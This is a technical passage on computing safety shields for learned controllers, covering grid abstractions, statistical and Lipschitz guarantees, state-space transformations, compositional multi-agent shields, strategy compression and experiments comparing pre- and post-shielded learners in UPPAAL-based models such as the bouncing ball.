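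Simulations can support a guarantee if we know something about how the system behaves between the sampled points. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys several hundred papers and distinguishes three sources of such guarantees: statistics, Lipschitz bounds and structural properties of the system.

**Lipschitz and growth bounds.** A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the distance between two states can grow in one period. A program can then simulate one point of a cell and add a margin of L times the greatest distance from that point to any other in the cell. Bounding each variable separately is often more precise. In free flight, a difference of 0.25 in both height and velocity becomes at most 0.275 in height and stays 0.25 in velocity. Simulating the centre of the cell in the earlier example gives the point (5.226, −0.731),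 and adding these margins gives the same box as before, with heights from 4.951 to 5.501 metres. One simulation with a valid bound therefore gives an over-approximation, whereas four simulations without a bound missed a cell.

Samari and colleagues note that this method gives a deterministic guarantee for systems without randomness. It needs samples in every cell, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

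However, the method fails at the bounce. If two balls fall at 5 metres per second from almost the same height, one may be just above the ground at the end of the period while the other has just bounced. Their velocities are then −5 and at least 4.25 metres per second, however close together they started, so no Lipschitz constant exists. A designer would have to bound the flight and the bounce separately.

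**Monotone systems.** A system is monotone if it preserves order, so a run that starts higher stays higher. We then need to simulate only the lowest and highest corners of a cell, because the successors of all other points in the cell lie between theirs. A ball in free flight is monotone in height and velocity, and the two corners again give the same box. The bounce breaks this property too, because a lower ball may already be rising while a higher one is still falling.

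*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) tests the idea on a vehicle model with a grid of 70 by 20 cells. An abstraction built from data was slightly less cautious than one computed from the equations with an added error margin, yielding 1,200 safe cells rather than 1,172. However, the data-driven abstraction used an ideal dataset. A random sample would fall into a target region of the required size with a probability of only about 2.3 in 100,000, so hitting one such region would take about 44,000 samples on average.

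**Statistical guarantees.** A guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it holds with a chosen confidence and allows a chosen small rate of exceptions. The accuracy test on the ball supports a guarantee of this type that, with very high confidence, at most 1 per cent of random moves are missing. Samari and colleagues point out that such methods give only probabilistic guarantees even when the system has no randomness. The exceptions are a problem for a safety game because the system may visit them repeatedly.

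Lipschitz bounds can remove these exceptions and leave only the confidence level. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) describes an algorithm that gives guarantees even when only a black-box simulator is available. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, provide a tool for this setting. It needs a simulator that can start from any state and a Lipschitz constant, but not the equations or the distribution of the noise. For each cell and action, it works as follows:

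1. It simulates M random starting points and surrounds each end point with a ball that is large enough to cover every other starting point in the cell under the same noise.
2. For each target cell, it counts the balls that lie entirely inside the cell and those that at least touch it.
3. It turns these two counts into a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving to the target cell.

The tool then finds the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of success, assuming the least favourable probabilities within the bounds. To make all the bounds hold at once, it divides the permitted error probability by the number of bounds. If no ball touches a target cell, the upper bound is about 5.3/M for a single interval at 99 per cent confidence, and only about 19.1/M when a million intervals must all hold with 99 per cent confidence.

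But the upper bound is never zero, because a finite number of samples cannot show that a random event is impossible. If every cell with a nonzero bound counted as a possible successor, the safety game would eliminate every cell. DARSY therefore uses a first batch of samples to select likely successors and an independent second batch to bound the probability of landing outside them, which it treats as a failure.

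Its safety guarantees therefore cover a limited number of steps. With 10,000 samples, a 19.1/10,000 chance of leaving the likely cells at each step adds up to about 3 per cent over 15 steps. Over the 1,200 decisions of a two-minute ball game, the guaranteed probability of staying safe would fall to about 10 per cent, even if the real system never failed.

### Safe sets learned from transitions

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate a safe set directly from recorded transitions, without counting moves between cells. They aim for a set from which some strategy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

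They assume that the system is a linear Markov decision process. The probability that action u takes state x into a set A must have the form

φ₁(x, u)ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u)ν_d(A),

where the designer knows the d functions φᵢ, called features, but not the measures νᵢ. The motion itself need not be linear. The assumption makes the expected value of any function of the next state a weighted sum of the features, so least squares can estimate the weights from data.

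The program works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the probability of staying in the set from then on, and lowers the estimate to

estimate − κσ(x, u) − dLδ.

The term κσ(x, u) allows for statistical error and is large where there are few similar data points. The last term covers the error from rounding the state to a grid point at most δ away, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the features. The program keeps the states whose lowered probability is still at least 1 − ε, and repeats the calculation with the smaller set until the set stops changing.

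This guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance, but here the program uses the data to choose the set, so it may pick one that looks safe because of chance errors in those data. Hashimoto and colleagues solve this by collecting a second, independent dataset and using it only to certify the finished set. Certifying each new set requires fresh data or a correction for repeated testing.

They tested the method on a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard learning task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They trained 30 learners of each of two types, with and without the safe set. With the safe set, the number that stayed within the prescribed limits throughout training rose from 9 to 30 for both types. The number that reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28 for one type and fell from 23 to 20 for the other.

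The theorem does not explain these results. The experiment uses 108 features, and even when they are scaled as the theorem assumes, the steepest feature changes by about 20 per unit of distance. A state can be about 0.005 from the nearest grid point, so the term dLδ is about 11, which would reduce every probability to zero. In the confidence term, Hashimoto and colleagues used a tuning parameter, which they distinguish from the theoretical confidence level. The evidence for safety is therefore the 30 runs without a failure, which, by the same calculation as for the ball, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 per cent.

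The sets of allowed actions also give a learner less freedom than a safe strategy from the cell game, which lets the learner take any allowed action at every step and remain safe. An action in these sets is safe only if a suitable strategy follows it, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that freely combining such actions over several steps may lose the guarantee. For example, a learner that accepts a 1 per cent risk (ε = 0.01) at each of 100 steps stays safe with a probability of only about 37 per cent.

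## Limiting the number of cells

Rigorous enclosures and simulations both repeat the same work for every cell, so their cost depends mainly on the size of the grid. If a designer divides the range of variable i into Nᵢ intervals and the automaton has L locations, then

number of cells = L · N₁ · N₂ · … · N_k.

With sampling, the program tries every action at n points per dimension in each cell and repeats each simulation m times:

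number of simulations = cells · actions · nᵏ · m.

In UPPAAL Coshy, the bouncing ball's velocity is divided into 1,300 intervals and its height into 550, and its automaton has two locations (Brorholt and colleagues). The next table compares this grid with two larger ones, all with two actions, n = 3 and m = 1. The ball's time was measured, and the other times were calculated by assuming the same number of simulations per second.

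| System | Cells | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 1,300 × 550 × 2 | 1,430,000 | 26 million | 218 seconds |
| Four variables, 100 intervals each | 100 million | 16 billion | 38 hours |
| Six variables, 100 intervals each | 1 trillion | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 390 years |

Halving the cell width in each of k dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ, which is 4 for the ball and 16 for a system with four variables. A designer can't always use wider cells instead. Brorholt and colleagues found that a coarser grid for the ball gave a strategy that allowed fewer actions, or none at all. Hashimoto and colleagues' grid grows the same way, and they say that guarantees like theirs are currently tractable only for continuous systems with few dimensions.

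### Leaving out variables

The easiest way to shrink a grid is to drop a whole dimension. The ball's model also contains a cost counter, a clock for the control period and the location of the player's automaton. The grid needs none of them, because the counter has no effect on safety, and the clock and the location each have the same value at every decision the player makes.

Dropping dimensions also helps with the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to balance a pole on it. The four variables are the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. The equations for the pole do not contain the cart's position or velocity, so a strategy that only has to keep the pole upright can ignore both. With 30 intervals per variable, this reduces the number of cells from 810,000 to 900. The cart's variables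 cannot be dropped if the cart must also stay on a track. According to the notes for the cart-pole code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *State-space Transformation Shielding*, it has not been possible to compute a strategy that controls both the angle and the position.

If an omitted variable matters, the strategy may be unsafe. A simulation needs a value for every variable, so Coshy gives each omitted variable its value in the model's initial state. Suppose a water tank must stay between levels 1 and 4. With the pump off, its level falls by at most 0.5 per period at quiet times and by up to 1 at busy times. If the model starts at a quiet time and the designer leaves the time of day out of the grid, Coshy simulates only quiet periods. It will then allow the pump to be off at level 1.5, and in a busy period the level can drop to 0.5. UPPAAL's official documentation, *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*,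 warns that excluding state variables may produce an invalid strategy.

A safe alternative is to let the opponent choose the value of the missing variable in every period. For the tank, this means assuming that any period could be busy, so the pump may be off only at level 2 or above. The strategy is then more cautious than necessary at quiet times.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe this kind of reduction as a regular step in building shields for finite models. The designer keeps only the features that matter to the safety requirement and writes a function that maps each of the learner's observations to a state of the smaller model. They say this can take considerable effort and expertise in modelling languages, and they count modelling among the main reasons few reinforcement learning projects use shields. Their library, TempestPy,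 automates the step only for a family of small grid worlds.

### States outside the grid

A finite grid also needs bounds. Coshy adds an extra cell for states outside them, which the user can declare safe or unsafe. Otherwise, the tool tests sample states outside the grid and declares the cell unsafe if any violates the requirement.

For the ball, one sample is in the location Stop at a height of 22 metres and a velocity of 26 metres per second, twice the grid's limits of 11 and 13. No real ball could be in this state, but it violates the requirement, so the extra cell counts as unsafe. As a result, the strategy forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast.

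Treating the extra cell outside the grid as unsafe can also rule out harmless states. In the 2023 version of the game, the ball starts at rest at a height of up to 10 metres. A ball dropped from 10 metres is falling at 13.7 metres per second after 1.4 seconds, just before it lands. That speed is outside the grid, and the player cannot prevent it because hits can only push the ball down. This starting state is therefore ruled out, although a fast ball is in little danger of coming to rest.

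Declaring the cell safe is reasonable for the ball, because a ball outside the grid has enough energy to reach at least 8.6 metres. Even after the worst possible bounce, it rises to 6.2 metres, where the player can still hit it. A proof would need to show that every ball returning to the grid enters a winning cell. Without such an argument, the designer should widen the bounds or accept the more cautious strategy.

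### Changing the coordinates

A grid works best when its edges follow the boundary between winning and losing states. This boundary is often curved, and a grid of boxes then needs many small cells to approximate it. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) transform the state space, keeping the boxes but changing the coordinates so that the boundary becomes nearly straight.

**The oscillator.** The simplest case is the point that circles the origin around a disc-shaped obstacle, where a grid of width 1 left no safe cells. They replace its coordinates x and y with an angle θ and a radius r:

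f(x, y) = (atan2(y, x), √(x² + y²)),

f⁻¹(θ, r) = (r cos θ, r sin θ),

where atan2(y, x) is the angle of the point (x, y) as seen from the origin. The obstacle is now the set of points with a small radius, so a straight edge bounds it. The radius never changes as the point moves, so a cell outside the obstacle can lead only to cells at the same distance from the origin. The program removes the cells that touch the obstacle and is finished, because no other cell leads to them.

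**Computing successors.** The grid lies in the new coordinates, but the equations of motion are in the old ones. To find the successors of a point t under action a, the program maps t back, simulates one period and maps the result forward:

Post_T(t, a) = f(Post(f⁻¹(t), a)).

It does this for points in each cell and then solves the cell game as before. At run time, the controller measures the state s, computes f(s) and looks up the cell that contains it. If the successors are exact or over-approximated and f is one-to-one, the strategy is safe for the original system. An enclosure tool would have to enclose the curved set that a box becomes in the old coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues used sampling, so their evidence for safety is again statistical.

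**The ball.** They replace the ball's height p with its mechanical energy per kilogram, e, and keep the velocity v:

f(p, v) = (9.81p + v²/2, v),

f⁻¹(e, v) = ((e − v²/2)/9.81, v).

If e = 60 and v = −2, the inverse gives a height of 5.91 metres. If the player waits, the ball is at 5.66 metres after 0.1 seconds and is falling at 2.98 metres per second, so e is still 60. If the player hits the ball, its downward speed rises to 4 metres per second and e rises to 66. A bounce multiplies e by β², which is between 0.72 and 0.94.

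Energy suits this game because the player loses when the ball has too little of it. Using energy also reduces the rounding error. On a grid of heights and velocities, the opponent can choose the worst state in the current cell at every decision, so the ball may appear to lose a little energy every 0.1 seconds. On the new grid, a ball in free flight stays in the same energy interval until it bounces or the player hits it. The velocity is still necessary because energy alone does not determine whether the ball is above 4 metres.

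**The cart-pole.** No quantity like energy was known to help here, so Brorholt and colleagues estimated the shape of the boundary. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells in the original coordinates, the full computation removed every cell. They stopped it after three rounds, while some cells were left, and fitted a curve through the middle of the remaining region:

q(θ) = −141.7θ³ − 4.55θ,

where θ is now the pole's angle in radians. At θ = 0.1, for example, the middle of the region is an angular velocity of about −0.6, which means that the pole is swinging back towards the vertical. They then replaced the angular velocity ω with its distance from the curve, ω − q(θ), and solved the whole game again on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. This time safe cells remained. A bad fit can't make the result unsafe, because the second computation does not rely on the first for its guarantee. It can only make the new grid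 less useful.

The table shows the measured savings. The satellite model is the oscillator model with several obstacles, an outer limit at radius 2, and actions that change the radius by 1 per cent.

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

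These ratios are approximate because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye to make the strategies look similar. The time saving for the ball is probably overstated. The 19 minutes in the 2023 study was for a grid of 3.6 million cells, while Brorholt and colleagues needed only 2 minutes and 14 seconds for 900,000. On a grid of 520,000 cells, the new coordinates therefore probably make the computation at most about 100 times faster, rather than nearly 900. The later test in Coshy supports this estimate. It used 1,300 cells, 650 for each location, and was 44 times faster, taking 5 seconds instead of 218.

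**Maps that are not one-to-one.** If several states map to the same point, the inverse returns all of them, and the program must include the successors of each. This makes the cell game harder to win. For the ball, energy and height determine the speed but not its direction:

v = ±√(2(e − 9.81p)).

Brorholt and colleagues report that a grid of energies and heights has no safe cells. This is because the opponent in the cell game may treat a ball rising after a bounce as falling at the same speed. The ball then bounces again almost immediately and keeps losing energy without ever getting back to 4 metres.

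Their theorem also covers such maps, but their definition of the safe set needs a correction for this case. They count a point as safe if some safe state maps to it, even if an unsafe state does too. Suppose the map is f(x) = |x| and the system must avoid x = −1 but may be at x = 1. Both states map to 1, which counts as safe, so the strategy could let the system reach −1. A point should count as safe only if every state that maps to it is safe. The correction does not affect the three examples in the table, because their maps are one-to-one.

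### One strategy for each agent

In a system of several agents, such as cars in a line, the number of variables grows with the number of agents. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate strategy for each agent, using only the variables that agent observes.

In the paper's main example, ten cars drive in a line, and all except the front one have a controller. Once a second, each controller chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Every car must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car in front. The whole system has 19 variables (ten velocities and nine distances), but each controller observes only three: its own car's velocity, the velocity of the car in front and the distance between them. With 100 intervals per variable, a grid for the whole system would have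 10³⁸ cells, while a grid for one controller would have a million.

For a local strategy to be safe, an observation must count as safe only if every state of the whole system that matches it is safe. Maps that are not one-to-one need the same rule. Suppose two agents can each move from 0 to 1, and only the joint position (1, 1) is unsafe. Position 1 is safe for agent 1 when agent 2 is at 0, and vice versa. If both agents therefore treat position 1 as safe, they may both move there and reach (1, 1).

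**Assumptions about the other agents.** Under this strict rule, a local strategy often doesn't exist. A car in the middle of the line cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. After a crash it comes to a standstill and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore number the cars from back to front and let each controller assume that the cars behind it keep their own distances. The rearmost car needs no assumption, and its strategy guarantees that it never hits the second car. The second car's strategy relies on this guarantee to ensure that it never hits the third, and so on. They prove that if agent i relies only on the guarantees of agents with lower numbers, the local strategies together keep the whole system safe. The agents do not have to communicate while they run.

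The order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose two robots approach a narrow crossing, and each must guarantee that they never collide, assuming the other guarantees the same. This assumption removes every collision from each robot's model, so neither strategy rules out any move, and both robots may enter at once. With an order, robot 1 has to be safe whatever robot 2 does, for example by staying out of the crossing. Robot 2 can rely on that and enter.

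Local strategies take far less time to compute than a strategy for the whole system, even for three cars, two of which have controllers. Brorholt and colleagues stopped the whole-system computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, that computation took 78 minutes and the local strategies took 3 seconds. With the full range of distances, one local strategy took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controllers in the ten-car line can use copies of it.

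A second example is a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, some of which can avoid running dry only if the tanks that supply them don't run dry. Computing the plant's strategies took less than a second. But in both examples the designers had to find suitable guarantees by hand, which they call an art. They also used discretised models and left continuous systems to future work.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that agents can rely on one another's promises in a circle if a program checks all the promises at once. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either, which matters if (1, 0) earns the highest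 reward.

The program looks for the largest set of joint states in which each agent has a set of allowed actions, and any combination of these actions keeps all the promises and keeps the system in the set. This gives the agents more freedom than purely local strategies, but the program must search the state space of the whole system, so the method doesn't solve the problem of too many cells. Adalat and colleagues tested it on finite models.

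### Compressing the finished strategy

Once the program has solved the game, it has a table of the actions allowed in each cell. At one bit per action, the ball's table takes about 360 kilobytes, which is too much for many small microcontrollers. Most neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so a program can merge them into larger boxes, called regions.

For the tank whose level changes by 0.5 to 1 per period, a grid from 0 to 6 with cells a quarter of a unit wide has 24 cells but only five regions:

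| Level | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | none |
| 1 to 2 | on |
| 2 to 3 | on, off |
| 3 to 4 | off |
| 4 to 6 | none |

A decision tree can store these regions. Each inner node compares one variable with a constant, such as "level < 2", and each leaf contains a set of actions. The controller follows the comparisons from the top of the tree to a leaf. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) had already used decision trees to make the strategies of several synthesis tools smaller and easier to explain. According to Brorholt and colleagues, earlier work on such trees focused on approximate representations. An approximation is risky for a shield because it may allow an action that the original forbids.

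With more than one variable, there are many ways to merge cells into boxes. Coshy comes with an algorithm called CAAP (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings), which starts from one region and extends it step by step in randomly chosen dimensions. Each extended region must satisfy three rules:

1. All its cells have the same set of allowed actions.
2. It does not overlap a region that the algorithm has already finished.
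3. It does not cut an original region in such a way that the rest is no longer a single box.

The first two rules keep the strategy unchanged, and the third prevents the number of regions from growing. In a plain grid, every original region is a single cell, so the third rule matters only when the input contains larger boxes. If an extension breaks the third rule by cutting a box, the algorithm tries to extend the region to the far edge of that box. If that also fails, or if the extension breaks either of the first two rules, the algorithm stops extending in that dimension. When no dimension is left, it stores the region and starts the next one.

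The algorithm then builds a tree from the regions, which may split some of them again because the comparison at the top of the tree cuts through the whole state space. Running CAAP again on the new tree can shrink it further, but Brorholt and colleagues found that the first run achieves most of the reduction. The final tree is not necessarily the smallest possible.

| System | Cells | Regions | Time to compute | Time to compress |
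|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Walker | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Compression saves storage but not synthesis time, because the program must compute the full table first. The compressed strategy allows exactly the same actions in every state, so it is as safe as the original, and it keeps any mistake caused by a missed move.

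A change of coordinates, by contrast, shortens the computation, and the two methods can be combined. CAAP reduced Coshy's energy grid for the ball from 1,300 cells to 79 regions. In the 2024 experiments, a similar reduction turned the ball's 520,000 original cells into a tree with 940 nodes, and the 650 energy cells into a tree with 49 nodes. Either tree would fit on a small device, but to produce the larger one, the program had to solve a game with 800 times as many cells.

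## Training and running a learned controller under the safe strategy

A table of safe actions can constrain a learned controller only if the training program can use it. For timed games, UPPAAL Stratego can train a controller within a safe strategy that Tiga computes. In the 2022 thesis, Brorholt explains that this does not work for hybrid models, because UPPAAL lets a designer specify clock rates as differential equations, which makes Tiga's synthesis problem undecidable. Stratego can still learn from simulated runs of these models, but the safe strategy has to come from another source.

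### From an imported table to a query

Brorholt computed the strategy in a separate Julia program, which stored the finished grid in a C library as a string with one character per cell. At every decision, the UPPAAL model called a function that looked up the current cell in this library and replaced the proposed action if the cell did not allow it. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues also used Julia for the strategy and Stratego for the learning.

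This approach needs two copies of the model, one to compute the strategy and one to train the controller, and a difference between them could make the strategy unsafe. Brorholt checked the copies by running the same simple controller in both. The results agreed for the ball. For the walker, who must cover a distance before time runs out, the average cost was 28.9 in Julia and 27.3 in UPPAAL (95 per cent confidence interval 26.5 to 28.1). Brorholt considered this close enough. The gap may be due to chance. Average cost is also a weak test, because an error that matters for safety might hardly change it.

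UPPAAL Coshy made the second copy unnecessary in 2025. The user now requests the strategy with a query, which for the ball is

`strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }`

The expression after `A[]` is the safety requirement that the ball is never in Stop. The braces define the grid by a range and a number of intervals for each continuous variable. To train a controller within the strategy, the user adds `under` and the strategy's name to an ordinary learning query.

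Coshy runs its simulations directly on the UPPAAL model, so Brorholt and colleagues no longer had to program them by hand for each system. It also accepts models that call C code. But Coshy still finds moves between cells by sampling, so it can miss some. UPPAAL's documentation therefore calls Coshy's commands approximate-control queries, and users still have to test the resulting strategy statistically.

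### Before or after training

In pre-shielding, the shield is active while the controller learns, so it takes only allowed actions from its first trial. In post-shielding, the controller learns without restrictions, usually with a penalty for violations, and the shield corrects its actions only after deployment. Brorholt notes that post-shielding may be the only option if a third party supplies the trained controller or if retraining would be too expensive.

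Pranger and Könighofer use the two terms differently. Their pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions, while their post-shield checks the action after the learner has chosen it. Either kind can be active during training. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can exclude forbidden actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but can bias the learning. For example, if the learner chooses to wait and the shield hits the ball instead, the learner records the result of the hit as the result of waiting.

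Brorholt's thesis used this kind of replacement during training. In a state where the shield allows only a hit, both choices have the same effect, so training does not favor the safe one. The trained controller therefore still needs the shield when it runs.

The ball game shows why correcting a controller after training can lead to extra hits. A hit adds the most energy when the ball is rising fast. When the ball is rising at 5 metres per second, a hit adds between 23.6 and 28 joules per kilogram, but at the top of the ball's flight it adds only 8. The shield forces a hit only when waiting longer could lose the ball. By then the best moment may have passed, and a weak hit means the ball soon needs another.

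The table shows results from the thesis. Each run lasted 120 seconds, and a new ball replaced each one that was lost. All learners had trained for 12,000 runs.

| Controller | Penalty for a lost ball | Hits per run | Lost balls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hits by choice, shielded | none | 69.2 | 0 |
| Pre-shielded | none | 36.9 | 0 |
| Unshielded | 10 | 0 | 5.06 |
| Unshielded | 100 | 40.5 | 0.054 |
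| Unshielded | 1,000 | 39.5 | 0.006 |
| Post-shielded | 10 | 69.2 | 0 |
| Post-shielded | 100 | 66.8 | 0 |
| Post-shielded | 1,000 | 63.7 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the unshielded learner stopped hitting the ball. This was poor even by its own measure, because the penalties came to about 51 per run, while the pre-shielded learner kept the ball in play with 37 hits. Brorholt suggests that the learning algorithm may have overweighted short-term costs. Adding the shield to this learner after training gave the same result as a player who never hits by choice.

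With a penalty of 1,000, the unshielded learner lost only about one ball in five and a half hours of play. But when Brorholt added the shield to this controller, the shield made about 41 of the 64 hits in each run, because the controller had learned to wait in many states where the shield does not allow waiting.

The pre-shielded learner needed fewer hits than any unshielded learner that usually kept the ball alive, so safety did not reduce performance in this game. Brorholt and colleagues found in 2023 that a pre-shielded learner also learned faster and produced a simpler strategy, because it did not explore unsafe states.

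### Five models and four penalties

The 2023 study compared the two methods on five models.

| Model | What the controller must prevent | What it should keep low |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | running out of time | cost of the moves |
| Ball | the ball coming to rest | number of hits |
| Cruise control | hitting the car in front | distance to that car |
| Voltage converter | output more than 0.5 volts away from 15 | voltage error and number of switches |
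| Oil pump | too much or too little oil in the tank | volume of oil |

Brorholt and colleagues trained unshielded and post-shielded controllers with violation penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated each resulting controller on 1,000 runs, excluding the penalties from the reported costs. Unshielded controllers with low penalties had the lowest costs but violated the safety requirement. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out. Overall, the pre-shielded controllers outperformed the post-shielded ones.

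Even when failure carries a penalty, a learner that minimizes its expected cost will accept any risk of failure that reduces its other costs enough. With a penalty of 1,000, it will accept a higher probability of failure to save one unit of cost, as long as the increase is less than one in 1,000. A larger penalty lowers this limit but never makes it zero.

Penalties and post-shielding both worked better for the walker than for the ball. In the thesis, up to 9 per cent of runs failed with a penalty of 10, but Brorholt observed no failures in tests of 100,000 runs with a penalty of 1,000. Post-shielded controllers trained with a penalty of 10 had lower costs than unshielded controllers trained with higher penalties. The walker needs only about nine moves per run, and the shield changed roughly one of them. Unshielded controllers trained with a penalty of 10 had the lowest costs, slightly below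 those of the pre-shielded ones. They could take risks, but Brorholt points out that the shield's coarse grid may also have ruled out some safe moves.

In cruise control, the controller can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down, so two actions may remain when the shield forbids one. Brorholt and colleagues tested whether a better choice between them would improve performance under post-shielding. They took a controller trained for 12,000 runs with a penalty of 10 and compared choosing at random with three other rules, using a further 4,000 runs for optimization.

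| How the shield chooses a correction | Cost | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimize corrections | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the learner's own ranking of the actions | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shielded controller, for comparison | 6,912 | not applicable |

(The study gives the change in cost for the learner's own ranking as −1.1 per cent, but 11,493 is 1.1 per cent above the baseline, so either the figure or the sign is wrong.)

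The rule with the lowest cost made the most corrections, and its cost was still 56 per cent above that of the pre-shielded controller. A plausible reason is that the rules apply only when the shield intervenes. Otherwise, the controller drives as it learned to without a shield and may keep getting into situations that need correction.

The Coshy paper applies the whole process to the ball. Brorholt and colleagues trained one learner only to minimize hits. It never hit the ball in 100 test runs, and it lost the ball in all 10,000 runs of a second test. A learner trained under the shield averaged 34.6 hits per run and never lost the ball in 10,000 runs. The first learner's failure is unsurprising because it had no penalty for losing the ball. The unshielded learner in the thesis, which had a penalty of 1,000, is a fairer comparison, although the two experiments used different versions of the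 model.

### What the guarantee assumes

All these tests simulated the same system that the shield was designed for. In a real system, the guarantee also depends on how accurate the model is. The ball's shield relies on the ball returning to at least 72 per cent of its height after every bounce. If a worn ball keeps only 80 per cent of its speed, it returns to 64 per cent of its height, and the shield may allow the player to wait when it is already too late to save the ball.

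Brorholt and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a model is available, because engineers can usually derive one from first principles and represent unknowns as random variables. But the shield can protect only against outcomes within the range the designer gave those variables.

The controller must also make its decisions on time. Suppose a water tank must stay at level 1 or above, and the level falls by up to 1 per period when the pump is off. At level 2.2 the shield allows the pump to be off, because the level will still be at least 1.2 at the next decision. If the controller misses that decision, the level can fall to 0.2. A designer can include known delays in the model. Coshy produced a slightly different shield for a variant of the ball game in which the time between decisions varies randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

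The controller also needs accurate measurements to look up the right cell. Overlapping cells can allow for sensor errors up to a known limit, but many models of sensor noise have no limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes that disturbances to the system stay within a known bounded set, but that sensor errors follow a normal distribution with known variance, so they can be arbitrarily large, though large ones are rare. If a designer allows for errors of up to five standard deviations and the controller reads the sensor ten times a second, an error exceeds this margin about once every two days.

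Unbounded disturbances to the system itself can make worst-case safety impossible. If the change in a tank's level follows a normal distribution, the tank could overflow within one period from any level, so the exact cell game has no safe cells. Coshy can then return a strategy only if its simulations miss the extreme outcomes. The designer has to accept a limit on the probability of failure instead of a worst-case guarantee.

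### Shields that allow some risk

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies such limits for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and known probabilities for every move. It calls a controller safe if it reaches a bad state with probability at most ν. Theorem 2 restates an earlier result that, for ν = 0, a single shield can make every controller safe without changing any that is already safe. Theorem 3 proves that, for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, this is not always possible.

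The counterexample has only five states. A coin toss sends a robot to room 1 or room 2, where it can take a safe action or a risky one that always leads to a crash. The overall probability of a crash must be at most 1/2. A controller that takes the risky action in only one room meets this requirement, but one that takes it in both rooms is certain to crash.

Suppose the robot is in room 1 and its controller proposes the risky action. Whether the controller is safe depends on what it would have done in room 2, but the shield observes only the current run. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a controller that would have avoided the risky action in room 2. If it allows risky actions in both rooms, it fails to stop the controller that always crashes.

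Heck and colleagues therefore propose several kinds of shield that each give up part of the ideal.

| Shield | Risky action in room 1 | Risky action in room 2 | Highest probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 1 |
| Saturated (one example) | allowed | blocked | 1/2 |

The pessimistic shield treats the controller as if it would have acted as dangerously as possible on all paths it did not take. By Theorem 4, this always keeps the risk within ν but may block safe controllers. The optimistic shield treats the controller as if it would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. By the same theorem, it never blocks a safe controller but may let the risk exceed ν.

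A saturated shield keeps the risk within ν and cannot allow any further controller without exceeding it. Theorem 5 establishes that such a shield always exists, but its proof does not show how to compute one. Heck and colleagues instead start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They go through recorded decisions one by one and allow each if the shield would remain safe. By Theorem 8, the resulting shield treats every recorded decision the same way some saturated shield would.

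This method can also run while the controller is in use, but it must wait until a run ends before allowing new actions. If it updated the shield immediately, it would allow the risky action in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would crash every time.

In one experiment, a drone had to make deliveries with at most a 20 per cent probability of failure. Without a shield, its controller failed with probability 24 per cent. A shield that allowed only the safest actions prevented all failures but accepted only 21 per cent of the controller's choices. The shield built from recorded decisions accepted 66 per cent and kept the risk at 20 per cent. Some of the new shields needed more than 400 megabytes of memory in the experiments, far more than the compressed tables for the ball.

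Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy uses a simpler rule that limits the risk of each action separately. The rule allows an action if the probability of eventual failure is below a threshold, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. It does not limit the risk of a whole run, because a controller may take many small, avoidable risks. In a test where the learner had to cross slippery ground next to lava, thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent prevented all but a small number of failures during training.

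### Probabilities estimated from data

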